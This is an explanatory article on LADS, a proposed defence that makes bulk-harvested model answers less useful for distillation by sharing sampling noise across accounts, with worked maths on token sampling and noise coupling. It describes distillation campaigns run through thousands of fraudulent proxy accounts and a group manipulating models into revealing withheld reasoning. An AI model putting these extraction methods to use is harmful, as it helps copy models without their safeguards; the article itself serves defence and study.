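# Defending language models against bulk copying by controlling the randomness of their sampling

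## How answers are sampled and how they are harvested

A company that sells access to a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, keeps the model on its own servers and sends customers only the answers. Someone who collects these answers in bulk can train another model on them to do much of what the original can do. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence, LADS, that makes such a collection less useful for training while each customer still receives ordinary answers. The provider leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and controls only the random numbers that turn them into text. Answers collected through many accounts then depend on one another, so training a copy on them is less effective than training it on the same number of unrelated answers.

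### From probabilities to text

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a common word, a fragment of a longer one or a punctuation mark. At each step the model takes the prompt, together with whatever text it has already produced, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities:

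pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and τ is the temperature, which the provider or the customer sets. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it out. As τ approaches zero, the probability of the top token approaches one and sampling becomes deterministic.

At any higher temperature, the provider's software has to pick one token from the distribution. Suppose the prompt is "Name a colour" and the vocabulary holds only three tokens. The software lays their probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, then draws a number u uniformly at random between 0 and 1. It outputs the token whose stretch of the line contains u.

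| Token | Probability at τ = 1 | Stretch of the line | Probability at τ = 0.5 | Stretch of the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.658 | 0 to 0.658 |
| Blue | 0.3 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.237 | 0.658 to 0.895 |
| Green | 0.2 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.105 | 0.895 to 1 |

If u is 0.62, the output at temperature 1 is Blue, and repeating the step with the same probabilities and the same u will always give Blue. At temperature 0.5, the same u gives Red, because the stretch for Red now extends past 0.62. So the probabilities and u together determine the token, and all the unpredictability of the output comes from u.

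To generate a full answer, the model repeats the draw for each token. It adds each new token to the text and computes the next set of probabilities from the result, so drawing Blue instead of Red early on can change everything that follows. With this method, a 500-token answer uses 500 random numbers, which together make up its sampling noise.

Software usually computes these numbers with a pseudorandom generator, which starts from a number called the seed, rather than taking them from a physical source of chance. The resulting sequence looks random, but the same seed always yields the same sequence. One seed can therefore supply all 500 numbers and, given the prompt and an unchanged model, determine the whole answer. Diao and colleagues write this as x = G(q, ε), where G is a fixed mapping from the prompt q and the sampling noise ε to the answer x. Their pseudorandom generator also uses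 a secret key held by the provider, so an outsider who guessed a seed still could not compute the noise.

An ordinary service effectively uses fresh noise for every request. Two people who send the same prompt get separate draws from the same distribution, and so does one person who sends it twice. A customer can't tell from a single answer which u was used to sample it, or whether anyone else's answer used the same one.

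### Training on another model's answers

Distillation, a common technique, means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) notes that developers use or authorise it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their flagship models, or to adapt models to fields such as the life sciences. The brief reserves the term "adversarial distillation" for malicious copying, which can reproduce a model's abilities without its safety measures. In security research, "model extraction" is a broader term for copying a model's abilities or parameters through its public interface, although *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) treats "distillation attack" and "model extraction attack" as synonyms. Here, "extraction" means unauthorised distillation, and the "distiller" is whoever collects the answers for it.

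In its common form the training is simple. The distiller sends prompts, stores the answers, and adjusts the student so that it assigns a higher probability to the stored text. The public interface normally returns text, so the distiller sees "Blue" and does not see the 0.3 behind it. That is why the number of independent answers matters. If a distiller asks for a colour n times and each draw is independent, the share of Red answers will typically miss the true 0.5 by about √(0.5 × 0.5/n), which is 0.05 after 100 answers and 0.005 after 10,000. A hundred answers that all came from the same u are one answer a hundred times over, and they leave the distiller no better informed than the first did. (An interface that returned the full list of probabilities would spare the distiller the repeated draws, and control over sampling noise would then protect very little.)

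Real distillers want mathematics and code, where an answer runs to hundreds of tokens and a problem may have several good solutions. Variety matters there too. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained a range of models on mathematics problems, some by distillation and some by reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts and training strengthens the correct ones. Reinforcement learning gave higher accuracy on a single attempt in almost every case. Distillation did more to raise the chance of at least one correct answer in many attempts, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning gave the best accuracy of all. They suggest that distillation heavily penalises a student for giving a low probability to something the teacher often produces, so the student learns the teacher's whole range of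 answers and the later training has more to select from. If they are right, distillers benefit from varied answers, and duplicates do not add variety. The evidence comes from small models (the combined training was tested only up to 3 billion parameters), and nobody outside the companies involved knows what real distillers do after they have collected their data.

A distiller can also get varied answers by varying the prompts. Sending 10,000 different problems yields 10,000 different answers, whatever the sampling noise. Controlling the draws can therefore reduce only the part of a student's gain that comes from varied draws. It could still have some effect on the known campaigns, because their prompts closely resembled one another. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) describes variations of a single prompt, a request to act as an expert data analyst, arriving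 tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. Diao and colleagues therefore concentrate on the distiller who wants one valuable skill and uses every query to copy it. Copying a model's general ability to follow instructions takes prompts from many more subjects and far more queries.

Some distillers harvest grades and training tasks rather than text for a student to imitate. Anthropic, which makes Claude, found that one laboratory had used the model to grade answers against a rubric, so that the grades could steer another model's reinforcement learning. A grade that would be the same for nearly every value of u contains hardly any sampling noise, so a defence that works through that noise will probably do little against this kind of collection. Distillers also had Claude write large numbers of new training tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *Disrupting a coordinated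 model-distillation campaign* that a group had manipulated its models into reproducing the hidden reasoning that the company withholds from customers, with the earliest activity in the first week of July.

### Why the queries come from thousands of accounts

Diao and colleagues point out that one account collecting enough data for a competitive model within a short period is fairly easy to spot and restrict because of its high query rate, whereas hundreds of accounts that each behave like an ordinary customer are not. They model the threat as a distiller with K accounts, each of which sends at most T queries in the time available, for a total of at most KT answers.

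Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese laboratories have used proxy services that resell it. These services run large networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each one that Anthropic bans. One network operated more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' queries with requests from unrelated customers. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which Anthropic published in September, reports that proxy services were opening thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, and that some were saving their customers' exchanges and selling them for training. The prompts in these exchanges come from people using the model for their own purposes, so a distiller who buys them may never need to send a query.

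Anthropic's February disclosure is the best public measure of the scale of harvesting. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese laboratories: over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic expressed high confidence in these attributions, which it based on IP addresses, request metadata and other traces of infrastructure, and in some cases on corroboration from other companies. However, Anthropic competes with these laboratories, and outsiders cannot check its logs.

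Dividing the two totals gives an average load per account:

16,000,000 exchanges / 24,000 accounts ≈ 667 exchanges per account

Anthropic did not publish this average, and it is rough. The counts for the three laboratories add up to at least 16.55 million exchanges, which would make it 690. The uneven load is a more serious problem. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges. If that means fewer than a thousand, each averaged more than 3,400 exchanges, about five times the overall figure, and the accounts in the other two campaigns averaged around 560. Where a proxy service mixed in other customers' requests, an account's total traffic was higher still. A reasonable central value for T is still 667, but several thousand is also worth testing.

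An average of 667 prompts per account is also unremarkable. Someone who sends 20 prompts each working day reaches that total in under seven weeks. Anthropic did not give the length of the campaigns, so the daily rate per account is unknown. However, a limit on each account's total volume that was low enough to stop a distiller working at this average would also catch many genuine customers.

The US government has since described the same pattern across several providers. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The six are the three that Anthropic had named, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The NSA (2026) announced the advisory on 8 September 2026, and WaterISAC lists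 it as AA26-251A. According to the agencies, the companies divide their queries among providers, cloud platforms and resellers so that the campaign can't be detected from any single point, and their software switches to another route when a provider blocks one.

Some of the advisory's details are uncertain. It dates DeepSeek's collection for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the models it says DeepSeek copied in that period include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Javaheri and colleagues recount that earlier allegations about R1 also drew a rebuttal and later resurfaced. The claim that queries were spread over many accounts and routes is better supported, since the agencies and Anthropic both describe the practice at length.

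Providers have responded mainly by trying to recognise distillers, with some success. Anthropic estimated in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), based on early evidence, that harvested data had fallen by around 90 to 99 percent. The agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive. A provider that follows this advice must first identify the right accounts, and any genuine customer it suspects by mistake will get altered answers.

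Under ordinary sampling, using many accounts does not lower the quality of the distiller's data. The noise in sixteen million answers is equally independent whether they come through one account or 24,000.

LADS makes spreading requests across accounts less useful to a distiller, without having to identify anyone. Suppose two accounts each ask for a colour at temperature 1, and the provider uses the same u for both. A customer with only one account still gets Red with probability 0.5, Blue with 0.3 and Green with 0.2. That account's answers also remain independent of one another if the provider draws a new, independent u for each later request. The change is visible only when someone compares the two accounts. They always receive the same answer, so both get Red with probability 0.5, whereas independent draws would make it 0.25. A distiller who pools the accounts therefore pays for two answers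 but learns only as much as from one. To extend this from a single repeated prompt to the varied prompts of a real service, LADS derives each seed from the prompt's meaning and the number of similar prompts the account has already sent.

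## Assigning shared random numbers across accounts

### The version without prompts

Diao and colleagues begin with a model that takes no prompt, such as one that generates random pictures. A service whose customers all send the same prompt would work the same way. The provider counts each account's requests and computes a seed s = SG(t) for the t-th one, where SG is a fixed private function that gives a different seed for each t. It then expands the seed into sampling noise and runs the model. The seed doesn't depend on the account, so every account's t-th request gets the same noise.

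If the first three seeds give u = 0.62, 0.17 and 0.91 for the prompt "Name a colour" at temperature 1, every account receives Blue, Red and Green, in that order. A distiller who sends the prompt three times from each of 100 accounts receives 300 answers, which are 100 copies of the same three. In general, K accounts that send T requests each collect KT answers but only T separate draws.

This version achieves little once prompts vary. If one account's fifth request is a geometry problem and another's is a cover letter, the two requests share noise, but the prompts are so different that sharing it hardly makes the answers more alike. If the second account later sends the same geometry problem as its ninth request, that request gets different noise, so the provider fails to couple the two geometry answers, which are the ones that mattered.

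### Counting by subject

Full LADS replaces the single counter with a separate one for each semantic bucket. The provider first divides all possible prompts into p buckets with a private function h. One way is to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and to assign it to the nearest of p chosen centres. When account k sends prompt q, the provider takes five steps:

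1. It finds the bucket, i = h(q).
2. It adds one to the account's bucket count aₖ[i], which started at zero.
3. It computes the seed from the bucket and the count, s = SG(i, aₖ[i]).
4. It feeds the seed to a generator F with a secret key κ, and expands the output into as many random numbers as the answer needs, ε = Expand(F_κ(s)).
5. It runs the unchanged model, x = G(q, ε), and returns x.

SG must be injective, meaning that different pairs of bucket and count always give different seeds. If no count reaches 1,000, a simple choice is s = 1,000 × bucket + count. Suppose bucket 4 holds requests for a colour and bucket 9 holds quadratic equations, and three accounts send three requests each.

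| Request | Bucket | Bucket count | Seed | Coupled with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 4 | 1 | 4001 | B2, C1 |
| A2 | 4 | 2 | 4002 | B3 |
| A3 | 9 | 1 | 9001 | B1, C2 |
| B1 | 9 | 1 | 9001 | A3, C2 |
| B2 | 4 | 1 | 4001 | A1, C1 |
| B3 | 4 | 2 | 4002 | A2 |
| C1 | 4 | 1 | 4001 | A1, B2 |
| C2 | 9 | 1 | 9001 | A3, B1 |
| C3 | 9 | 2 | 9002 | none |

The nine answers come from four seeds. LADS couples seven pairs of answers here, each within a single bucket. The version without buckets would have coupled nine pairs, but only three of those pairs would have had prompts on the same subject. No account uses a seed twice.

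The requests don't have to arrive close together. A new account that asks for its first colour six months later will also get seed 4001, if the provider still uses the same key and functions. Request C3 is not yet coupled with another request, but it will be once another account sends a second quadratic equation. Two coupled requests for a colour share their noise, but may still get different text if they are worded differently.

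### Why a single account receives ordinary answers

Diao and colleagues call the method lossless because it provides distribution preservation and within-account independence. Both properties are easiest to prove if we first treat F_κ as an ideal random function, which works like a table of independent random numbers between 0 and 1, with one row for each seed. The provider looks up the row for the seed and uses its numbers in order.

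For a single request with prompt q, each possible answer has the same probability as in ordinary sampling. The bucket and the count determine the row before the provider reads any number in it. The first number in the row is uniform between 0 and 1, so it selects each possible first token with the probability that the model gives it. Given that token, the second number selects the second token in the same way, and so on to the end. The probability of a complete answer is therefore the product of the model's token probabilities. Other accounts may read the same row, but that does not change the distribution of the numbers in it.

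Within-account independence holds because any two requests from the same account get different seeds. Requests in different buckets have different bucket numbers, and requests in the same bucket have different counts because the count goes up between them. The pairs of bucket and count therefore always differ, and since SG is injective, so do the seeds. Different seeds select separate rows of independent numbers, so the two answers use independent noise.

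Customers usually read one answer before they write the next prompt, so earlier noise can influence which row comes next. This is harmless because a random function returns independent uniform values on distinct inputs even when someone chooses each input after seeing the earlier results. *PURA* (2026), a paper on watermarking (hiding a statistical signal in a model's text so that its maker can later recognise it), includes this lemma. *CertMark* (2026), also on watermarking, gives the intuition that the table could be filled in only as requests arrive, with a fresh value for each new input and the stored value for a repeated one. A single account never repeats an input, so it always gets fresh values, and its whole history of prompts and answers has the same joint distribution as under ordinary sampling.

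The seed has to contain both the bucket and the count. Without the count, an account that repeated a question would get the same noise every time. *PMark* (2025) describes this fault in watermarks such as SemStamp that compute their key from the meaning of the preceding text. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SOLO*, measured a similar fault in the default watermark in vLLM, a program for running language models, which computes the noise from a fixed key and the last four tokens. When they requested ten short answers to each trivia question from a 7-billion-parameter model, all ten were identical for 99.9 percent of the questions, against 36 percent without the watermark. Each answer on its own still followed the model's probabilities, but agreement among the ten, which normally helps to show whether the majority answer is right, predicted correctness no better than chance.

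This problem is hard to avoid with watermarks because a detector must reconstruct the noise from the text alone. *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark* (2025) proves that no detectable watermark can preserve the model's distribution over repeated queries of one prompt with a fixed key. LADS avoids the problem because nobody has to recover the noise from an answer, so the provider can use a count that isn't in the text.

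Leaving out the bucket would cause a different fault, because an account's first colour request and its first quadratic equation would share noise. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) reports an experiment in which all questions in a given pass through a multiple-choice test used the same seed. Each answer alone still followed the model's distribution, but the answers in a pass leaned towards the same letters. The variance between passes in the shares of A, B, C and D was 11.8 times what it was after the answers were shuffled across passes. With independent draws, the ratio was 1.03.

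### What the proofs rest on

The lossless properties are exact if F_κ is an ideal random function. A real F_κ is a fixed calculation with a finite key, so we rely on the standard cryptographic assumption that, without the key, no efficient test can distinguish its outputs from those of a random function. Under this assumption, no practical test can distinguish a single account's answers from ordinary ones, because such a test could also be used to distinguish F_κ from a random function. Guo and colleagues make the same assumption for their watermark. They also assume, as LADS must, that the sampler turns uniform noise into tokens with exactly the model's probabilities.

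Generators made for statistical work may fall short of this standard. Philox, for example, produces random numbers by encrypting a counter. According to *Parallel Random Number Generation*, part of the documentation for the Python library NumPy, each distinct key gives Philox an independent stream, but the encryption uses weak cryptographic components. That is suitable for simulations, where nobody is trying to predict the next number, but a provider needs a cryptographic generator if its opponents would gain from predicting it. Some older generators also produce visibly related sequences from regularly spaced seeds, such as 4001 and 4002, if the software sets their starting state carelessly.

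Seeds must also be distinct. If a provider computes them by hashing the bucket and the count into a fixed-length number, two different bucket-count pairs can occasionally produce the same seed. According to NumPy's documentation, the number of streams is enough to put an upper bound on this risk. An account with 10,000 requests has about 50 million pairs of requests, and there are about 4.3 billion possible 32-bit seeds, so the chance that at least one pair shares a seed is around 1.2 percent. With 128-bit seeds, it is about 1 in 10³¹. Resetting an account's counts to zero while keeping the old key causes a far worse failure, because the account then reuses all its old seeds.

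The proofs also assume that an account's prompts do not depend on what other accounts have received. Suppose two colleagues have never asked for a colour. One of them asks and gets Blue, and the other, having seen this, sends the same prompt. The second answer is now certain to be Blue, although the model gives Blue a probability of only 0.3. Each account taken alone still receives Blue 30 percent of the time, so the properties hold as stated, but they say nothing about a person who can see both screens. (What this means for customers as a group is a separate matter.)

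### Sharing only part of the noise

A provider can also make two accounts' noise similar without making it equal. Diao and colleagues did this in their experiments with image generators, which turn a grid of Gaussian random numbers into a picture. They computed each number as

ε = √α · Z + √(1−α) · W

Here Z is the shared noise from the seed, W is noise drawn only for this request, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Z and W are independent standard normal variables.

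A sum of independent normal variables is normal. The mean of ε is 0, and its variance is α × 1 + (1−α) × 1 = 1, so ε is standard normal and the model receives the kind of noise it was built for. The square roots are needed because with plain weights α and 1−α, the variance at α = 0.7 would be 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, and the noise would be too weak.

Now let two accounts share Z while each has its own fresh noise, W₁ or W₂. Since Z, W₁ and W₂ are all independent of one another, every cross term in the covariance vanishes except the one from Z:

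Cov(ε₁, ε₂) = Cov(√α · Z, √α · Z) = α · Var(Z) = α

Both variances are 1, so the correlation is also α. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary sampling, and setting it to 1 gives full LADS. Within one account, the noise remains independent across requests because each request has a new seed and fresh noise.

This formula does not carry over directly to text. A weighted sum of two uniform numbers is not uniform, so using it to select tokens would distort their probabilities. *TextSeal2* (2026) solves the problem for a watermark by converting uniform numbers into normal ones, mixing those, and converting the result back. The same steps would work for LADS. If r is the shared uniform number, w is fresh standard normal noise and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the provider would use

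u = Φ(√α · Φ⁻¹(r) + √(1−α) · w)

The expression in brackets is standard normal by the argument above, and applying Φ to a standard normal variable gives a uniform one.

Suppose r = 0.885, so Φ⁻¹(r) = 1.2. Under full sharing, two accounts that request a colour both get Green. With α = 0.7 and fresh noise of −0.5 for the first account and 0.9 for the second, the mixed values are about 0.73 and 1.50. Applying Φ converts these to u = 0.77 and u = 0.93, so the first account gets Blue and the second gets Green. Over many requests, the correlation between the two accounts' values of u is (6/π) · arcsin(α/2), which is 0.68 here, slightly below α.

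Choosing at random between the shared seed and a fresh one is simpler and works for any kind of noise. In their language experiments, Diao and colleagues gave prompts in the same bucket the same seed with probability 0.7 and different seeds otherwise, to imitate imperfect assignment to buckets. If a service instead has each request independently use the shared seed with probability 0.7, two matching requests both use it with probability only 0.7² = 0.49. For 70 percent of matching pairs to share the seed, each request has to use it with probability about 0.84.

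### How many buckets, and how good

Prompts in a small bucket have nearly the same meaning, so shared noise has a stronger effect on their answers. But smaller buckets also mean more of them, so two accounts less often reach the same count in the same bucket. To see how quickly the overlap disappears, suppose a distiller has 100 accounts that each send 667 prompts, the average per account in the campaigns Anthropic disclosed, and that the prompts spread evenly and at random over the buckets that cover their subject.

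| Buckets touched | Prompts per account in each bucket | Accounts that share a typical seed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 67 | nearly all 100 |
| 7,500 | 0.09 | about 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0007 | usually 1 (about one answer in 16 has a partner) |

With ten buckets, almost every answer shares a bucket with answers from nearly all the other accounts, but one bucket may cover all of algebra, and shared random numbers will do little to correlate a factorisation with a word problem. With a million buckets, the few prompts that share one are close in meaning, but most answers are effectively independent. A useful number lies in between and depends on how repetitive the distiller's prompts are. The near-identical prompts that Anthropic described would fall into far fewer buckets than this calculation assumes, so answers would remain coupled even if the prompts were divided much more finely.

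Diao and colleagues used 7,500 buckets for each of two sets of mathematics problems and 20,000 for a set of coding tasks, roughly the number of original problems in each set. Since the teacher model had also produced nine rewordings of every problem, a typical bucket held about ten versions of one question. This grouping is close to ideal for the defence, but a live service has to define its buckets without a list of the problems a distiller will send. The two proofs hold however the provider divides up the prompts, so the provider could use smaller buckets for mathematics and code, where copying is most valuable, and larger ones for small talk.

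For the same reason, bucketing mistakes somewhat reduce the provider's protection but do not affect the answers of a single account. One kind of mistake separates prompts that belong together. If request B2 in the example had been placed in its own bucket, it would have had a new seed and no partners, and the distiller would have gained an independent answer. B3 would then have been account B's first request in bucket 4, with seed 4001 instead of 4002. This would have coupled different answers and left fewer pairs.

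The opposite mistake is to put unrelated prompts in the same bucket. Sharing noise between them is mostly useless, and the extra prompt raises the account's count, which changes the seeds of its later requests in that bucket. If B1, a quadratic equation, had landed in the colour bucket, account B's two colour requests would have had seeds 4002 and 4003. The first would have been coupled with A2 instead of A1 and C1, and the second would not have been coupled with any request. Such shifts matter less for accounts with long histories in a bucket, because a request shifted by one place usually still shares a seed with some other account's request.

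Separation errors can add up quickly. Diao and colleagues analyse buckets made by locality-sensitive hashing, a method that usually assigns nearby points to the same bucket. Let η be the share of prompts that lie far from every centre, and π₁ the lowest probability that a prompt near a centre lands in that centre's bucket. The expected number of extra buckets is at most KT(η + 1 − π₁). For the distiller above, KT is 66,700, so even with fairly accurate assignment (η = 0.01 and π₁ = 0.95), the limit is about 4,000 extra buckets, though the task may have only a few hundred natural ones. The true number may be well below the limit, since several stray prompts can land in the same bucket, but the limit rises in proportion to the number of queries.

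Diao and colleagues imitated both kinds of error in their image experiments by making each bucket from four randomly chosen picture categories and sending some requests to a random bucket instead of the right one. A distiller who worked out the boundaries between buckets could also cause errors deliberately, by rewording prompts to fall on different sides of them, so the provider keeps h private.

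### The older use of shared random numbers

Simulation researchers have coupled random draws since the 1950s, using a technique called common random numbers. *History of Improving Statistical Efficiency* (Barton, Nakayama and Schruben, 2017) cites an early discussion by Conway, Johnson and Maxwell from 1959, who noted that a computer can repeat a sequence of random numbers and so compare two alternatives under identical conditions. For example, an engineer comparing the speed of two queueing systems can run both with the same arrivals, so that they are busy during the same hours.

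Glasserman and Yao (1992), in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, explain the benefit with the variance of a difference. In simplified notation, where X and Y are the results of the two systems,

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

The systems themselves determine the two variances, but the person running the simulation controls the covariance. If shared noise makes it positive, the comparison becomes more precise. Someone who pools the results wants their average, and there the sign is reversed:

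Var((X + Y)/2) = ¼ [Var(X) + Var(Y) + 2 Cov(X, Y)]

If two quantities each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.7, the variance of their difference falls from 2 to 0.6, while the variance of their average rises from 0.5 to 0.85. A distiller is in effect taking an average, so LADS uses the old technique of sharing random numbers to increase the distiller's variance.

Simulation researchers also had to decide which draws to match, a problem they call synchronization. Glasserman and Yao give conditions under which it is best to use the same random numbers for corresponding events, such as service times in each of two queues. In LADS, the bucket and the count determine which requests correspond.

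However, shared noise does not always produce a positive correlation. Wright and Ramsay (1979), in *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers*, simulated a typical inventory system in which shared noise made the results of different policies negatively correlated, and so made the comparison less precise. In LADS, negatively correlated answers would help the distiller, because their average is more accurate than the average of independent answers. Glasserman and Yao trace the benefit of common random numbers to two conditions: the systems should respond in the same direction to a change in the noise, and similar systems should give similar results under the same noise. Whether a language model meets these conditions depends partly on how the sampler converts random numbers into tokens.

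## How alike a shared seed makes two answers

Two accounts that share a seed get identical answers to identical prompts if the model's arithmetic comes out the same both times. But the prompts in a bucket are usually only similar. "Name a colour" and "Pick a colour" lead to slightly different probabilities, so the same noise may select different tokens. How often this happens depends on how much the probabilities differ and on the rule that turns noise into a token.

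### Two rules for choosing a token

The colour examples so far use the inverse-cumulative rule, in which one uniform number picks a stretch of the line. The Gumbel-max rule uses a separate uniform number uᵢ for each token in the vocabulary. It converts each uᵢ into Gumbel noise, gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ), adds the noise to the token's log-probability, and outputs the token with the largest total, ln pᵢ + gᵢ. For example, the three numbers for "Name a colour" might be 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3.

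| Token | Probability | ln pᵢ | uᵢ | gᵢ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 | −0.693 | 0.4 | 0.087 | −0.606 |
| Blue | 0.3 | −1.204 | 0.7 | 1.031 | −0.173 |
| Green | 0.2 | −1.609 | 0.3 | −0.186 | −1.795 |

The output is Blue, because a lucky draw has made up for its lower probability.

The token with the largest total is always the one with the smallest value of −ln(uᵢ)/pᵢ, so we can picture the rule as a race. Each value is an exponential waiting time with rate pᵢ, and the chance that a token finishes first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. The rates are probabilities that add up to 1, so token i wins with probability pᵢ. Both rules therefore give every answer the right distribution, and the guarantees to a single account hold under either.

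Diao and colleagues assume Gumbel-max in their mathematical description of text generation. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, also works this way. Gumbel-max needs far more random numbers than the inverse-cumulative rule, but the provider doesn't have to store them, since the seed regenerates them all.

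### How often two prompts get the same token

The usual measure of the gap between two distributions p and q is the total variation distance:

d = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The distance d is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If one model answers "Pick a colour" with Red 0.48, Blue 0.31 and Green 0.21, and the other model's probabilities differ from these by 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, then d = ½(0.02 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.02.

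Two draws from these distributions can agree with probability at most 1 − d, or 98 percent. Reaching that limit for every pair of distributions requires a sampler that knows both of them. LADS never does, because the second request may arrive months after the first answer has gone out. Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, studied this situation as a problem about two parties who share random numbers but cannot communicate. They prove that under Gumbel-max,

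P(same token) ≥ (1 − d)/(1 + d)

For d = 0.02 this is 0.98/1.02, or about 96.1 percent. With independent noise, the two colour prompts would get the same answer only 37.5 percent of the time.

The proof uses the race. Token j wins under both prompts if −ln(uⱼ) is smaller than −ln(uᵢ)/max(pᵢ/pⱼ, qᵢ/qⱼ) for every other token i. These are exponential times again, with rate 1 for token j and rate max(pᵢ/pⱼ, qᵢ/qⱼ) for each rival, so

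P(both choose j) = 1 / Σᵢ max(pᵢ/pⱼ, qᵢ/qⱼ)

where the sum includes j itself, which contributes 1. Now multiply the top and bottom of the fraction by the smaller of pⱼ and qⱼ. The top becomes min(pⱼ, qⱼ), and the bottom is at most Σᵢ max(pᵢ, qᵢ). Adding up over all tokens j gives a probability of at least Σ min(pⱼ, qⱼ) / Σ max(pᵢ, qᵢ). The minimums add up to 1 − d and the maximums to 1 + d, which gives the bound.

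For the two colour prompts, the exact formula gives 97.9 percent, almost the best possible. Daliri and colleagues saw the same tendency in real models. They took the next-token distributions of a large and a small version of Google's Gemma 2 at 32 positions in each answer and drew from each pair 20,000 times with shared noise. Agreement under Gumbel-max was often close to 1 − d.

No other rule could raise the guarantee. Suppose one prompt splits its probability evenly between Red and Blue, another between Red and Green, and a third between Blue and Green. Any two of these distributions are at distance ½. No colour is possible under all three prompts, so at most one of the three pairs of answers can match at a time. At least one pair must therefore match no more than a third of the time, which equals the guaranteed rate of (1 − ½)/(1 + ½).

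### Why the inverse-cumulative rule can agree less often

With the inverse-cumulative rule, the reworded colour prompt moves the boundary between Red and Blue from 0.5 to 0.48 and the one between Blue and Green from 0.8 to 0.79. The two accounts get different colours whenever u falls between an old boundary and its new position, so they differ 3 percent of the time, compared with 2.1 percent under Gumbel-max.

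The gap can be much wider with a large vocabulary. If 100 tokens are equally likely, each has a stretch of length 0.01. If a rewording then moves all of the first token's probability to the last, the distance d is only 0.01. But each of the 98 tokens in between starts 0.01 earlier, so its new stretch doesn't overlap its old one. The two accounts agree only if u is above 0.99, which happens 1 percent of the time. Under Gumbel-max they would agree 98 percent of the time.

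In this example, token 51 replaces token 50 although neither probability has changed. This can't happen with Gumbel-max, where another token can replace the winner under a second prompt only if its probability has risen relative to the winner's. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, use this property, called counterfactual stability, to find out how a text would have continued if one of its words had been different. They also tried the inverse-cumulative rule on Meta's small Llama 3 8B-Instruct model. Reusing the noise still made the texts more alike than fresh noise did, but less so than with Gumbel-max. Since an individual customer can't tell the rules apart, a provider that wants strong coupling has good reason to choose Gumbel-max.

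### From one token to a whole answer

Each position in an answer has its own noise, so as long as two answers match, the bound applies again to the next token. The chance that they match throughout is the product of the chances at each step. If d is 0.02 at every token, the guaranteed agreement is 96.1 percent. At that rate, the first difference comes on average after about 25 tokens (1/0.039), or roughly one sentence. In the table, the less favourable end of each range is what Gumbel-max guarantees, and the other end is the best that any method could achieve.

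| d at each token | Agreement per token | Average position of the first difference | Chance that the first 100 tokens all match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.8 to 99.9% | 500 to 1,000 | 82 to 90% |
| 0.005 | 99.0 to 99.5% | 100 to 200 | 37 to 61% |
| 0.02 | 96.1 to 98% | 25 to 50 | 2 to 13% |
| 0.1 | 82 to 90% | 5 to 10 | below 0.01% |

In real text, d varies from token to token. It is close to zero, whatever the prompt, for the many tokens that are nearly forced, such as the rest of a long word or a closing bracket. It is larger where the model could go several ways, such as when it chooses a method for solving a problem. The chance that two answers match completely depends roughly on the sum of d over all the tokens. Once that sum reaches somewhere between 0.35 and 0.7, the answers are as likely to differ as to match.

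After the first difference, the model is continuing two different texts, which makes further differences more likely. If one solution begins by factorising and the other by completing the square, the next-token distributions can differ so much that the shared noise hardly matters.

Position-by-position noise raises agreement only at matching positions, as De Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore (2025) point out in *Waste Not, Want Not*. If two answers are the same except that one begins with an extra "Sure", every later word in that answer sits one position further along and meets noise that the other answer used for a different word. De Mijolla and colleagues wanted chatbots to answer reworded questions more consistently, so they recycle the noise. After each token, the sampler draws a new number for the winner, and every losing token keeps its remaining waiting time. Exponential waiting times are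 memoryless, so these remainders have the same distribution as fresh draws, and the researchers prove that each answer still follows the model's distribution exactly. A token that was close to winning at one position is still close at the next, so the same word can turn up in both answers at different places.

LADS could use recycling and keep both of its guarantees, since each answer would still have the correct distribution and different seeds would still supply independent noise. Diao and colleagues do not discuss recycling.

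### Experiments with shared noise

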